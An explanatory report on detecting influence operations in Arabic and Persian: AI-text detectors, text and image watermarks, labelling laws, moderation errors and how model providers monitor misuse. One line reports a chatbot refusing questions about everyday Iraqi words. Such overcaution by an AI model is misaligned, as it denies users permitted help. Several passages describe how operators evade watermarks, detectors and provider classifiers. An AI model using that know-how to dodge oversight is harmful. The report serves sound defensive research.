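A detector is more useful once behavioural evidence has picked out a cluster of accounts, partly because the base rate is higher. If half of such clusters are networks, the same detector's flag on one comment is right about 95 per cent of the time, instead of 15 per cent.

Pooling also gives the detector more text. Twenty comments of 20 tokens contain 400 tokens, about as many as an article. In the original example, the odds that a commenter belongs to the network start at 1 to 99, and each flag multiplies them by 18, the recall divided by the false positive rate (0.90/0.05). If a detector flags both of two comments from the same account, the probability of membership rises to 77 per cent, and with three out of three it reaches 98 per cent.

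This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, but they usually are not. If Zahra is a real person who corrects every comment with a chatbot, or whose ordinary style looks predictable, the detector may flag all her comments. Ten flags on one account may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

Comparing whole groups of accounts is safer. Suppose a detector flags most of the comments from 24 accounts in a cluster of 30. The investigator runs it on genuine users who comment in the same dialect under the same posts, and it flags most of the comments from 30 per cent of them. If the 30 accounts were unconnected people like these, about 9 would be flagged, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 5, so the excess of 15 needs another explanation. Because both groups write in the same dialect, even a detector with a high false positive rate can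 be informative, as long as it doesn't flag nearly everyone.

The comparison has to use evidence that wasn't used to find the cluster. If an investigator picked the 30 accounts because their comments sounded like ChatGPT, a high score from the detector adds almost no new evidence. The comparison group may also contain undiscovered fake accounts, which would make the cluster look more normal than it is.

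Antonakaki and Ioannidis see these detectors as complementing methods that look for coordination, and note that the detectors have limited reliability on short posts in several languages. The two approaches fail in different ways. A network whose staff write everything themselves will pass a text detector, however many posts an investigator pools. A genuine campaign group whose members all use the same chatbot to write their appeals could look exactly like the cluster of 30. A high share of machine-written posts is a good reason to investigate who runs the accounts, but it can't show that their identities are false.

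## Watermarks and signed records of origin

A provenance mark is a watermark or signed record that the company running a generator adds to show where content came from. Finding one is usually much better evidence of AI use than a detector's estimate, which relies on incidental patterns in machine-written text. However, only some generators add these marks, and text watermarks need more words than most comments contain.

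### Counting green tokens

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known text watermark in 2023. Before the model chooses each token, software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often. The lists change with the preceding token, so readers don't notice any words being overused.

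Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green, and the green tokens together have a 25 per cent chance of coming next. If the software multiplies the weight of each green token by 2.8, that chance rises to about 48 per cent. The boost has almost no effect where only one word makes sense. After *bismillah al-rahman*, for example, the next word is almost certainly *al-rahim*, whether or not it is green.

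To check a text, someone with the key repeats the division at each token and counts the green ones. If $\gamma$ is the green share of the vocabulary, $T$ the number of tokens and $G$ the number of green ones, the test, as *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) sets it out, is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

An unmarked text should have about $\gamma T$ green tokens, and $z$ is how many standard deviations the actual count is above that. The table uses $\gamma = 0.25$ and texts in which 48 per cent of the tokens are green.

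| Tokens | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens found | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.25 | 12 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 25 | 48 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 50 | 96 | 7.5 |

Chance would almost never produce a z of 7.5, but a z of 2.7 is much weaker evidence than it looks. The usual bell-curve approximation implies that about one unmarked comment in 250 would score that high, but an exact calculation gives about one in 93. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also warns that z-scores produce more false positives than expected, and *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) uses the exact test instead.

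In the earlier example, an influence network wrote 100 of the 10,000 comments under an Arabic news outlet's posts. Suppose every comment has 25 tokens, all the network's comments carry the watermark and no genuine commenter uses the same model. A checker that flags comments with at least 12 green tokens would find about 58 of the network's comments and wrongly flag about 106 genuine ones.

Pooling an account's comments solves much of the problem of short texts, since eight comments contain 200 tokens. Pooling also works better for watermarks than for the results of an AI-text detector, because the key assigns green tokens at random and a person with a predictable style is no more likely to use them. Repeated phrases are an exception. If "May God protect Iraq" happens to be mostly green, an account that posts it daily will look more suspicious each time. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* therefore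 counts each distinct pair of consecutive tokens only once.

### Watermark strength in Arabic and Persian

The results of counting green tokens vary between languages, even though the count requires no knowledge of the language. Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, tested six watermarks on three open-weight models in eleven languages, including Arabic. For each combination, they generated 500 texts with the watermark and 500 without, each up to 200 tokens long. In one test the models continued a given sentence, and in the other their chat versions answered prompts written by native speakers.

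The table shows the share of watermarked texts detected, averaged over the eleven languages, with the range across the three models. The same threshold applied to all languages and was set to flag 1 per cent of unwatermarked texts overall.

| Watermark | Continuing a sentence | Answering a native speaker's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | 97–99% | 39–69% |
| SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind | 99.7–100% | 60–94% |
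| XSIR, built to survive translation | 22–78% | 4–27% |

The last column is closer to how influence operators use chatbots. Setting a separate threshold for each language raised Arabic detection by 44 percentage points for one variant of the green list, with Qwen answering prompts, but lowered it by 12 points for SynthID-Text with Gemma. The drop suggests that the shared threshold had been wrongly flagging too much unmarked Arabic.

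No language did worst in every test, and the writing system did not explain the gaps between languages. Detection depended more on how reliably a model responded in the language of the prompt. Without a watermark, 68 per cent of the Mistral chat model's responses to Arabic prompts counted as Arabic, and watermarking lowered this by an average of 16 percentage points. An operator would notice responses in the wrong language and might switch to a better model. All three models were small, so these figures may not apply to the latest versions of ChatGPT or Claude.

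Nemecek and colleagues did not include Persian, Urdu, Kurdish or any Arabic dialect in their study. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) reports that its watermark design still worked in low-resource languages, but the test used fewer than 100 texts per language. Persian and Arabic words often split into several tokens, so a comment has more tokens to count. However, a watermark has little influence over tokens that are easy to predict, and whether the extra tokens help overall is an open question.

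### Translation

*Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (2024) found that existing watermarks grew weaker when text was translated. Arabic results are among the worst. In *Evaluating the Robustness and Accuracy of Text Watermarking Under Real-World Cross-Lingual Manipulations* (2025), the AUC after translation between Arabic and English was as low as 0.55 for the green-list watermark and 0.57 for a variant, barely better than guessing. XSIR was designed to withstand translation, but it had the lowest average detection rates in the table above even before the text was translated.

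Translation is less of a problem when operators ask for the finished text in the language they need. Storm-2035's staff wrote prompts in Persian and received English comments, so a watermark would have been in the English text from the start. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude's translations also carry a mark, because Claude chooses every word. If an Iranian wrote her own complaint and used Claude only to translate it, the translation would therefore be marked too.

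Heavy editing can weaken or remove text, image and audio marks alike, so a missing mark proves little.

### Who marks text and who can check it

Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). Anthropic adopted a version of the same method for Claude models released after 2 August 2026 and is extending it to older ones. This version uses the key and the last few words to make the otherwise random choice between words that would fit equally well, rather than boosting a green list. Anthropic applies it worldwide and has promised a tool for outsiders to check text. The mark contains no information about the user, and it can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

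OpenAI has been more cautious. In October 2026 it announced that it would watermark ChatGPT text by default only in the EU, though customers who build on its models can turn the watermark on anywhere. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's checker found the watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages on psychology and 95 per cent of 400-token ones, with a target false positive rate of 1 per cent. The checker did much worse on mathematics, where word choice is more constrained. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use it.

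An Iranian operator's comments might therefore carry OpenAI's mark if their VPN server is in the Netherlands but not if it is in Texas, depending on how OpenAI decides who is in the EU. An investigator who suspects that a text is AI-generated but doesn't know which model produced it has to ask each company separately, because each has its own key. Text from an open-weight model carries a mark only if whoever runs the model adds one.

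### Signed records and invisible image marks

Images and sound offer more room for a mark than a short comment does. Companies use two main methods, often together.

C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is an open standard for signed records. The tool that makes a file records its own identity, when it made the file and any later edits. It adds a short code calculated from the file's contents and signs the record with a private digital key. Anyone with C2PA software can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. Camera makers and news organisations also use the standard, so a record can help show that a photograph is real.

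The record is stored as metadata, which is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, format changes and screenshots among the causes. A platform can read the record when a user uploads a file and use it to label the post, even if the platform then strips the record from the copy that others download. A clip that goes from Telegram to X and then Instagram could lose its record at any step.

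SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, is part of the pixels or sound itself. Google puts it in the images and videos its generators produce, and OpenAI added it to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* recounts how the mark exposed a fake hospital photograph of the US senator Mitch McConnell in July 2026, even after people had shared screenshots of it across several platforms. SynthID gives less detail than a signed record, so OpenAI uses both.

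The public can check images and audio on OpenAI's website, but it recognises only content from OpenAI's tools. Google offers a check through its Gemini chatbot. gen-ai.news' *Google’s new SynthID website can identify AI-generated media* (2026) describes a separate site for images, video and audio that opened in October.

The watermark may be more reliable than the tools for reading it. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) repeatedly asked Gemini about an image posted by the White House. Gemini first reported signs of Google's AI in the image and later reported that Google's AI had not made it. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking outlet, found that Gemini's result for one file could carry over to the next in the same chat. After checking a real image, Gemini missed the watermark in an AI video. Using a separate chat for each file should avoid this mistake.

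In October, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. A light AI edit can add a watermark to a real photograph, so the scene may be real even when the detector is correct.

### Labelling duties in the EU and China

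Much of the recent activity is a response to the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, publishers have had to label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). AI providers must also make their output identifiable by machine. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with this second duty, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

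The accompanying code of practice is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to it by August, according to Information Age. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* reports that the code requires marks only on text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, and most comments in influence operations are far shorter than that.

Operators often request comments in batches, though, and a dozen comments of 25 tokens each total 300 tokens. If a provider applies the limit to the whole response, each comment could carry a fragment of the mark. Investigators could then recover the mark by pooling the comments, if they could identify enough of the accounts that posted them.

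China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require AI services to put a record in each file's metadata and, in many cases, to add a visible label. Platforms have to look for these signs and warn users about content that is or appears to be AI-generated. The platforms' duty applies when somebody else uploads the file, a step that the AI Act's duties for providers and publishers do not cover.

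Covert operators have no reason to label their own posts, so these laws affect them mainly through the generators they use. A Gulf contractor using an open-weight model that doesn't mark its output can ignore the laws.

### Fakes from the 2026 Iran war

The clearest case of a mark exposing a clip that spread among Arabic speakers is a 16-second video on X from 29 March 2026. It appeared to show Iranian forces holding captured Israeli soldiers on a beach, and it got more than 15,000 likes and about 900 comments in three days. Annie Lab's *False* (2026) notes that most Arabic-language comments seemed to accept the claim, while several English ones suggested that the video was AI-generated. Another post presented the same men as 43 captured Americans, despite the Israeli flags on their sleeves.

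NewsMeter, an Indian fact-checking outlet, used Gemini to detect a SynthID mark in the clip, and Annie Lab got the same result when it repeated the check. A name visible on the clip also led Annie Lab to an Indonesian Facebook page, whose owner had posted the video a day earlier with a label saying that it was AI-generated. The invisible SynthID mark was still in the video when it appeared on X, but the label was missing because it was part of the Facebook post.

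In another case, the Tehran Times, a newspaper affiliated with the Iranian state, published a satellite image that supposedly showed damage to a US radar site in Qatar. Dataconomy reports that SynthID helped identify it as a picture of a US base in Bahrain, altered with one of Google's AI tools.

These checks are not always fast. ORF Middle East lists several fakes from the first days of the war, including an altered image with a SynthID mark, probably the one from the Tehran Times, that circulated for two to three days before fact-checkers exposed it. It also lists a real video of an Israeli strike on a Yemeni port, recaptioned as an Iranian attack on a US airbase in Saudi Arabia. Exposing that one took about three days, and Full Fact had to match its landmarks to satellite images. The mark may have saved so little time because someone still had to suspect the image and run the check. A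 platform that scanned every upload could have flagged it immediately.

The Yemeni footage was real, so no AI mark would have exposed it. Summers (2026), in *Old videos and AI fakes cloud Middle East conflict*, found other old and unrelated clips among the false war footage, and Dataconomy mentions scenes from a video game. An operator can therefore avoid provenance checks by putting a false caption on a real video, without needing an unmarked generator.

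An equally clear Persian case is harder to find. SBS's *'A massive reality check'* describes how a fake video of prisoners moving into Evin Prison almost misled a journalist at the Australian broadcaster's Persian service. The video fitted a story the journalist was already working on, and Iran's internet blackouts made it harder to check with people there. A SynthID check could have shown that the video was fake only if it came from a generator that uses SynthID.

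Genuine images can also be dismissed as AI-generated. After US strikes hit a primary school in Minab on 28 February, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) recounts how opposition accounts in the diaspora called it AI-generated, although later verification showed that it was authentic. The absence of an AI watermark would not have disproved their claim, since many generators don't add one. A signed record from the camera would have been better evidence, if it had survived the upload. Such records can also endanger people who film protests or strikes inside Iran, if they reveal when and where they were filming.

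### Marks and coordinated accounts

Image and video watermarks transfer almost perfectly between languages because SynthID checks pixels, not captions. If the AI videos in the Azerbaijani network that Meta removed in 2026 carried such a watermark, a checker who knew no Azerbaijani could have found it. Text watermarks transfer less well, and there is hardly any evidence on whether they transfer to Persian.

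Neither watermarks nor signed records of origin show that accounts are working together. They trace content to a generator, and SynthID does not identify the customer who used it. The creator of the video of captured soldiers was open about using AI. The people who reposted it may have belonged to a network, or they may have believed the video was real.

Text watermarks can still add evidence about a cluster that investigators found by its behaviour. Suppose they pool 80 comments of 25 tokens each, and a third of the comments came from a model with the green-list watermark described earlier. The green share would be only about 33 per cent, but z would be 7.9. If a tenth of the genuine comments under the same posts came from that model, a sample of 80 genuine comments of the same length would have a z of about 2.4. The difference would be good evidence that the cluster uses the model unusually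 heavily. Like a detector's results, it would not show that the accounts' identities are false.

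## Where platform classifiers fail in Arabic and Persian

By the time an investigator pools a cluster's comments, the platform's classifiers have usually scored each one for signs of incitement, hate speech, spam or support for a terrorist group. These classifiers help determine which accounts a person looks at first, and they can silence genuine users who are arguing with a network. They aren't designed to detect influence networks, and Meta doesn't need them to establish coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB), which it judges by deception and coordination.

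Classifiers sometimes remove posts that break no rule (over-enforcement) and sometimes fail to remove posts that do (under-enforcement). Both errors can occur in the same language. The evidence for this is fairly good in Arabic and thin in Persian.

### From post to removal

Platforms differ in the details, but moderation usually follows these steps:

1. Software identifies the post's language, which may determine which classifier or reviewers handle it.
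2. A classifier scores the post, say from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to break a rule.
3. The platform compares the score with its thresholds. It might remove posts above 0.95 automatically, send those between 0.6 and 0.95 to reviewers and leave the rest alone.
4. Reviewers work through a queue, which also contains posts that users have reported. Meta ranks posts by the severity of the suspected violation, how widely they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules.
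5. The platform acts. It may remove the post, give the account a strike or show its posts to fewer people, and the user can usually appeal.

The table shows likely mistakes at the first four steps.

| Step | Dialect Arabic | Arabic in Latin letters | Persian | Mixed languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The label "Arabic" hides the dialect | Software takes it for a European language | A short greeting such as *salam* looks the same in Arabic | One label covers the whole post |
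| Classifier | Local words are new or have another meaning | Spellings are missing from the training data | Conversational forms are missing from the training data | It understands only part of the post |
| Threshold | It suits formal Arabic | Scores are too low to trigger anything | It suits another language | The harmless part lowers the score |
| Queue | The reviewer comes from another region | The post goes to the wrong language team | Too few reviewers know the slang | The reviewer reads only one of the languages |

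A classifier may mistake expressions of affection for violent language. A Lebanese grandmother may tell a child *to'oborni*, "may you bury me", and an Iranian may thank a friend with *ghorbunet beram*, "may I be sacrificed for you". A classifier whose training examples of death and sacrifice came mainly from news reports could score both phrases as violent. It could also give a low score to a real threat in slang that was missing from its training data.

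Moving the threshold can't fix a classifier's poor performance in a dialect. Suppose a classifier scores threats in formal Arabic around 0.9 and harmless posts around 0.1, so a threshold of 0.6 separates them well. Suppose also that in Iraqi dialect, it scores threats from 0.3 to 0.9 and harmless posts from 0.1 to 0.8. Raising the threshold would flag fewer harmless posts but miss more threats, and lowering it would do the opposite. The platform needs a classifier that better distinguishes threats from harmless posts in Iraqi dialect.

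### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

The most detailed review of such mistakes covers the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, had asked for an independent check for bias in moderating Arabic and Hebrew posts, and Meta commissioned it from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). Between September 2021 and April 2022, BSR interviewed Meta staff and affected users and examined internal data and individual cases.

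BSR found that Meta made both over-enforcement and under-enforcement errors in Arabic and Hebrew, but in different proportions. Over-enforcement was greater in Arabic, even after BSR adjusted for the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers in Israel and Palestine, while under-enforcement seemed greater in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and moderators in the weeks before the fighting.

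A lack of resources can therefore lead a platform to miss violations when it has no classifier, and to remove harmless posts as well when it has a poor one. Hebrew had an advantage at the review stage, because the language is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel, so reviewers were likely to understand both the words and the context.

BSR suggested two causes for the mistakes in Arabic. Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect, and its classifiers were probably less accurate in Palestinian Arabic than in other dialects. The classifiers were trained on reviewers' decisions, so if reviewers misread Palestinian posts, the classifiers could reproduce those errors.

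Other mistakes had little to do with a classifier. An employee of a Meta contractor took terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a blocklist. Instagram and Facebook users who searched for the hashtag then couldn't find posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Cases for review also rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few Arabic and Hebrew reviewers to handle them. Wrongful strikes reduced the reach of some accounts and stayed in place if users didn't appeal.

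BSR found no intentional bias, but did find unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. Its report is good evidence of these mistakes and some of their causes. It doesn't give error rates, and nobody knew what share of posts in either language broke the rules. Some of the difference between the languages may also have come from Meta's terrorism policy, which follows US law and affects Palestinians more because Hamas governed Gaza.

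*Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) reports on Arab annotators' judgments of 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, with ten people assessing each post. It found a clear gap between how the annotators understood Facebook's rules and how Facebook applied them. Such disagreements affect classifiers directly, since whoever labels the training posts decides what counts as a violation.

### Moderating Maghrebi Arabic

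Maghrebi Arabic, the group of dialects spoken in North Africa, has an estimated 100 million speakers, according to the Internet Society Foundation's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025). The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), an American digital rights organisation, still counts it as low-resource because there is too little data to train accurate AI models. The organisation compared it with Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua through interviews with social media users, digital rights advocates and others.

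In *New CDT research report*, CDT's research director, Thakur, blames inaccurate automated moderation in the Maghreb on poor training data and a lack of diversity on the teams that build language tools. Users who suspect political censorship often turn to "algospeak" (altered spellings and code words meant to confuse the software). Some also organise mass reporting, because ordinary reports seem to achieve little. Interviews are a good way to learn about these habits, but they can't show how often a classifier is wrong.

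Disguised spelling and mass reporting by ordinary users both make influence networks harder to recognise. Operators disguise words to get past filters, as the freelancers who wrote "fr@nce" did. If genuine Moroccans and Algerians do the same because they expect their posts to be wrongly removed, disguised spelling is weaker evidence of an operation. Mass reporting by real neighbours can also look like a coordinated attack.

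### Slogans, insults and martyrs

Several Oversight Board cases involved words whose meaning depends on context. In 2023 the Board overturned Facebook's removal of a post that used *marg bar*, literally "death to", about Iran's supreme leader. Iranian protesters commonly use the phrase to mean "down with". In a 2022 case, an Instagram post listed Arabic insults for effeminate men, including *zamel*, to reclaim them. Meta removed the post as hate speech, restored it on appeal and removed it again after another user reported it.

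In 2024 the Oversight Board found that the Arabic word *shahid*, usually translated as "martyr", accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms. Meta had treated the word as praise whenever it referred to someone on its list of dangerous individuals, although *shahid* has several meanings and Persian and Urdu speakers use it too. The rule itself was too broad, so a more accurate classifier would only have enforced it more consistently.

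The Board later asked Meta to assess each year how often it misses veiled threats against human rights defenders and how often it mistakes political speech, such as the Iranian slogan, for a threat. At the end of 2025, Meta was still considering whether this was feasible, and argued that accuracy is hard to measure when a threat depends on local context.

After a case about a video of Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, the Board also asked Meta to review whether the training data for its video classifier covered enough languages, dialects and conflicts. Meta completed the review and says the data was broad and that it had worked on areas with too few examples, but it is sharing the details only with the Board.

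### Accuracy and reviewers by language

Meta's main public measure of over-enforcement is precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it above 90 per cent on Facebook and 87 per cent on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) shows that it had reached about 91 and 92 per cent by mid-2026, so about one removal in ten was still a mistake.

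Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people check samples of removed content in several languages, but the published figure is global and could hide a serious problem in Arabic. If Arabic made up 5 per cent of removals and only 70 per cent of those were correct, precision of 92.1 per cent across all other languages would still give a global figure of 91 per cent. The measure also leaves out violations that Meta missed.

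The Oversight Board has asked Meta for hate speech accuracy results that can be compared across languages or regions. At the end of 2025, Meta listed this request as in progress and had launched the first version of a new measurement system.

The number of moderators is a rough proxy for how well a platform covers a language. In late 2023, X told EU regulators that it had 2,294 moderators whose main language was English and 12 whose main language was Arabic. These figures are old, and they don't show which dialects the moderators know. If all 12 were Egyptian, for example, they could not cover Moroccan or Iraqi posts well.

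### Tests of open classifiers

Researchers can test a classifier more freely when its developers publish the model or the data. In OffensEval 2020, a competition to detect offensive tweets, the best system had an F1 score of 0.92 in English and 0.90 in Arabic. The competition did not include Persian. Entrants had thousands of labelled Arabic tweets to train on, so the result suggests that Arabic is not much harder than English when such data exists. It is much weaker evidence of how well a classifier would handle a dialect or a crisis that its training data doesn't cover.

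Newer open classifiers often check conversations with chatbots instead of social media posts. Meta's Llama Guard 3, released in 2024, officially supports eight languages, not including Arabic or Persian. It may still work in those languages to some extent, but a developer would have to test it first.

A useful test would compare a classifier's performance on English, formal Arabic, several Arabic dialects, Arabic in Latin letters and conversational Persian. Native speakers should write the posts, because translating English examples tends to produce formal sentences without the slang that causes mistakes. The test should report recall and the false positive rate separately for each kind of text, because a classifier that misses threats and one that removes endearments could have the same F1 score.

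### Dialect routing and language models

Meta has since tried to fix one of the causes BSR identified. In November 2024 it launched a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and gives priority to moderators likely to understand it, as Meta (2025) reports in its final update on BSR's recommendations. Meta expects fewer mistakes but gives no error rates from before and after the change. The system can't always identify a dialect because many posts fit several regions, but that matters less if a reviewer from any of those regions would understand the post.

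In 2025 Meta also began to rely less on automated detection and more on user reports. This change should reduce wrongful removals by classifiers, but it requires users to notice violations and believe that reporting them will help. Maghrebi users had little faith in reporting. A network with hundreds of accounts can also file reports against its opponents.

The larger change is the move to large language models. A traditional classifier learns from labelled posts, while a language model can also check a post against a written rule. Its general training may allow it to recognise *marg bar* as a protest slogan, even if nobody has labelled an example. This could help most in dialects with little labelled data.

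Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that the company's newer systems cover languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, whereas the older ones covered about 80 languages. Meta already had an Arabic classifier in 2021, so coverage was never the main problem for Arabic. A figure like this includes Iraqis as Arabic speakers whether or not the model understands Iraqi dialect.

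Meta says it compares each new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only if it consistently does better than existing methods. In a language where existing methods work badly, a system can meet that standard and still perform poorly. The comparison also depends on the reviewers understanding the dialect.

The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have replaced roughly half of all human moderation requests. Meta planned to raise that share above 90 per cent for some types of content by the end of the year.

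In Meta's tests, the models made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 per cent more violations. But some employees told The Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). The employees also described "skeleton teams" that had lost much of their staff, which makes mistakes harder to correct.

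Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 10 of them in Arabic dialects, and a model makes 87, 15 of them in the dialects. The total falls by 13 per cent, while mistakes in the dialects rise by half. Meta's average doesn't rule this out, and the employees' remarks don't establish that it happened in Arabic or Persian.

Outside counts are also inconclusive. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The increase may partly reflect more people contacting the group, and the figures aren't broken down by language.

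Claude Fable 5 refused to answer some questions about everyday Iraqi words, a direct sign that newer safety systems can still misread dialect. But that safeguard protects a chatbot, so its error rate may not apply to Meta's moderation.

The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists better moderation in low-resource languages as a possible benefit of LLMs, and trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language as a risk. The Board has had confidential early access to Meta's system and is asking for research on low-resource languages. Its report could provide some of the missing evidence if Meta lets it publish results for each language.

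### How a missed post can delay an investigation

Classifiers can help investigators by flagging suspicious posts, moving them up a reviewer's queue and recognising material from a network that Meta has already removed. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes a similar division of work, in which expert investigators look for new behaviour and large-scale detection keeps known offenders away.

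Suppose a network posts hostile Persian replies under a broadcaster's videos. If a classifier recognises the slang, a reviewer may see ten of the replies in one morning and notice that the accounts all joined in the same week. If the classifier misses the slang, the replies stay near the bottom of the review queue or never enter it. The accounts' shared devices and timing would still reveal the coordination, but an investigation might begin months later.

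Better classifiers would solve only part of this problem. Many influence posts express ordinary opinions that break no content rule, so a perfect classifier should ignore them. Most also get few views, so they rank low in Meta's queue in any language. Bogus Bylines' comments, for example, mostly got few likes.

Content tools are probably more useful against groups that return with recognisable material. In the first half of 2026, Meta removed about 9,000 accounts and other assets belonging to a terrorist organisation, apparently active in Syria and Iraq, that was trying to return, and used language models to automate enforcement against it. Meta also says image recognition helped investigators find violating content about ten times faster. A terrorist group has to show its name or symbols to attract recruits, but an influence network can drop its old slogans and personas, as the Iranian network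 that came back with cruder accounts did. Behavioural and technical traces therefore matter more for detecting influence networks.

Over-enforcement can also help a network. If a classifier wrongly removes an Iranian dissident's *marg bar* post and gives the account a strike, fewer people see the dissident's replies to the network's fake accounts. The fake accounts may keep their full reach by using mild language.

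Two of Meta's Iranian cases are consistent with slower detection outside English. One network began targeting English speakers in the summer of 2025, and Meta removed it before the end of the year, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). In March 2026, Meta reported removing a larger network that had targeted Azerbaijanis and had been active since 2022. But the second network may have started small or hidden its connections better, and two cases are too few to isolate the effect of language. Meta could make a comparison possible by publishing when each network first posted, when investigators first noticed it and which languages it used.

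## How model providers watch for misuse, and how well it works in Arabic and Persian

A model provider can notice an influence network before it posts anything, because the operators have to tell the model what they want. OpenAI has caught Persian-speaking operators several times since 2024, and Anthropic has banned a user it links to Emirati officials. The number of operators the providers miss is much harder to judge, because their threat reports describe individual cases without giving error rates, and the most relevant public test of their models uses only English.

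### From refusal to ban

The model itself may refuse to help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The campaign went ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI learned this only because the same user returned about two weeks later and asked the model to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

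Providers also run automatic classifiers on users' requests and the model's answers. In its 2025 report on the commercial service that ran more than 100 personas, Anthropic credited such classifiers along with Clio, a tool that groups similar conversations so analysts can look for patterns. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or part of an operation, so it looks for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging each exchange separately.

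This may partly make up for a classifier that works badly in Persian. If it flags only 10 per cent of an operator's suspicious prompts, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 30 is $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or 96 per cent. But if it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary prompts, 26 per cent of innocent users who send 30 prompts will get at least one flag. The provider then has to look for repeated flags or other evidence, and a classifier that flags one suspicious prompt in ten will seldom produce many flags.

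Operators can also spread their work over many accounts. A Russian-speaking malware developer, whom OpenAI called ScopeCreep, signed up with temporary email addresses and abandoned each account after one conversation. OpenAI's automated system for detecting cyber abuse still caught the activity. OpenAI doesn't explain how it connected the accounts, but each conversation improved the same program, so the code could have linked them. A provider can also compare login addresses and sign-up details.

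Human investigators then try to find out where the output went. In a case linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large Telegram following, OpenAI saw a user generate seven comments with one prompt and found six of them on six X accounts. One comment had more than 150,000 views and another had 57. An investigator can search for an exact Arabic sentence as easily as an English one, but the search fails if the operators rewrite the text in dialect before posting it.

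Some investigations begin with a tip, such as the Cambodian case in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), which started with a lead from WhatsApp. Others begin with a group that analysts already know. In January 2025, Google reported that it had examined the Gemini prompts of groups its threat analysts were tracking, and that Iranians accounted for about three quarters of the use by influence operators. This method works in any language, but analysts can't use it to find a group that nobody has noticed.

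### What operators reveal in their prompts

When Storm-2035's operators posed as Scots, X saw only the English comments, while OpenAI saw the operators request them in Persian, a dozen at a time. A Persian request for English text is not very revealing by itself, because many Persian speakers have innocent reasons to make one. A Persian request for a dozen opinions from a dozen supposed Scots is much more suspicious.

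Operators also use chatbots for office work, which can reveal more about an operation than its propaganda does. The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed alongside Bogus Bylines used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI mostly did not see these operators create campaign content with its models. Yet it rated the operation Category Five on the Breakout Scale, higher than any other it had disrupted. Monitoring only the models' output for propaganda would have found little. Darren Linvill told NPR that the operators wanted a shortcut, and that in this case it helped get them caught.

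Other operators have given away how their networks work:

- A Chinese operation had ChatGPT write a performance review with timelines, target platforms and instructions for maintaining accounts. OpenAI found that the network's behaviour on social media closely matched it.
- A user in Pakistan, working on a campaign in Argentina, asked for help with instructions that required each fake account to post 20 times a day. OpenAI also saw a Russian-speaking colleague translate another set of instructions into English.
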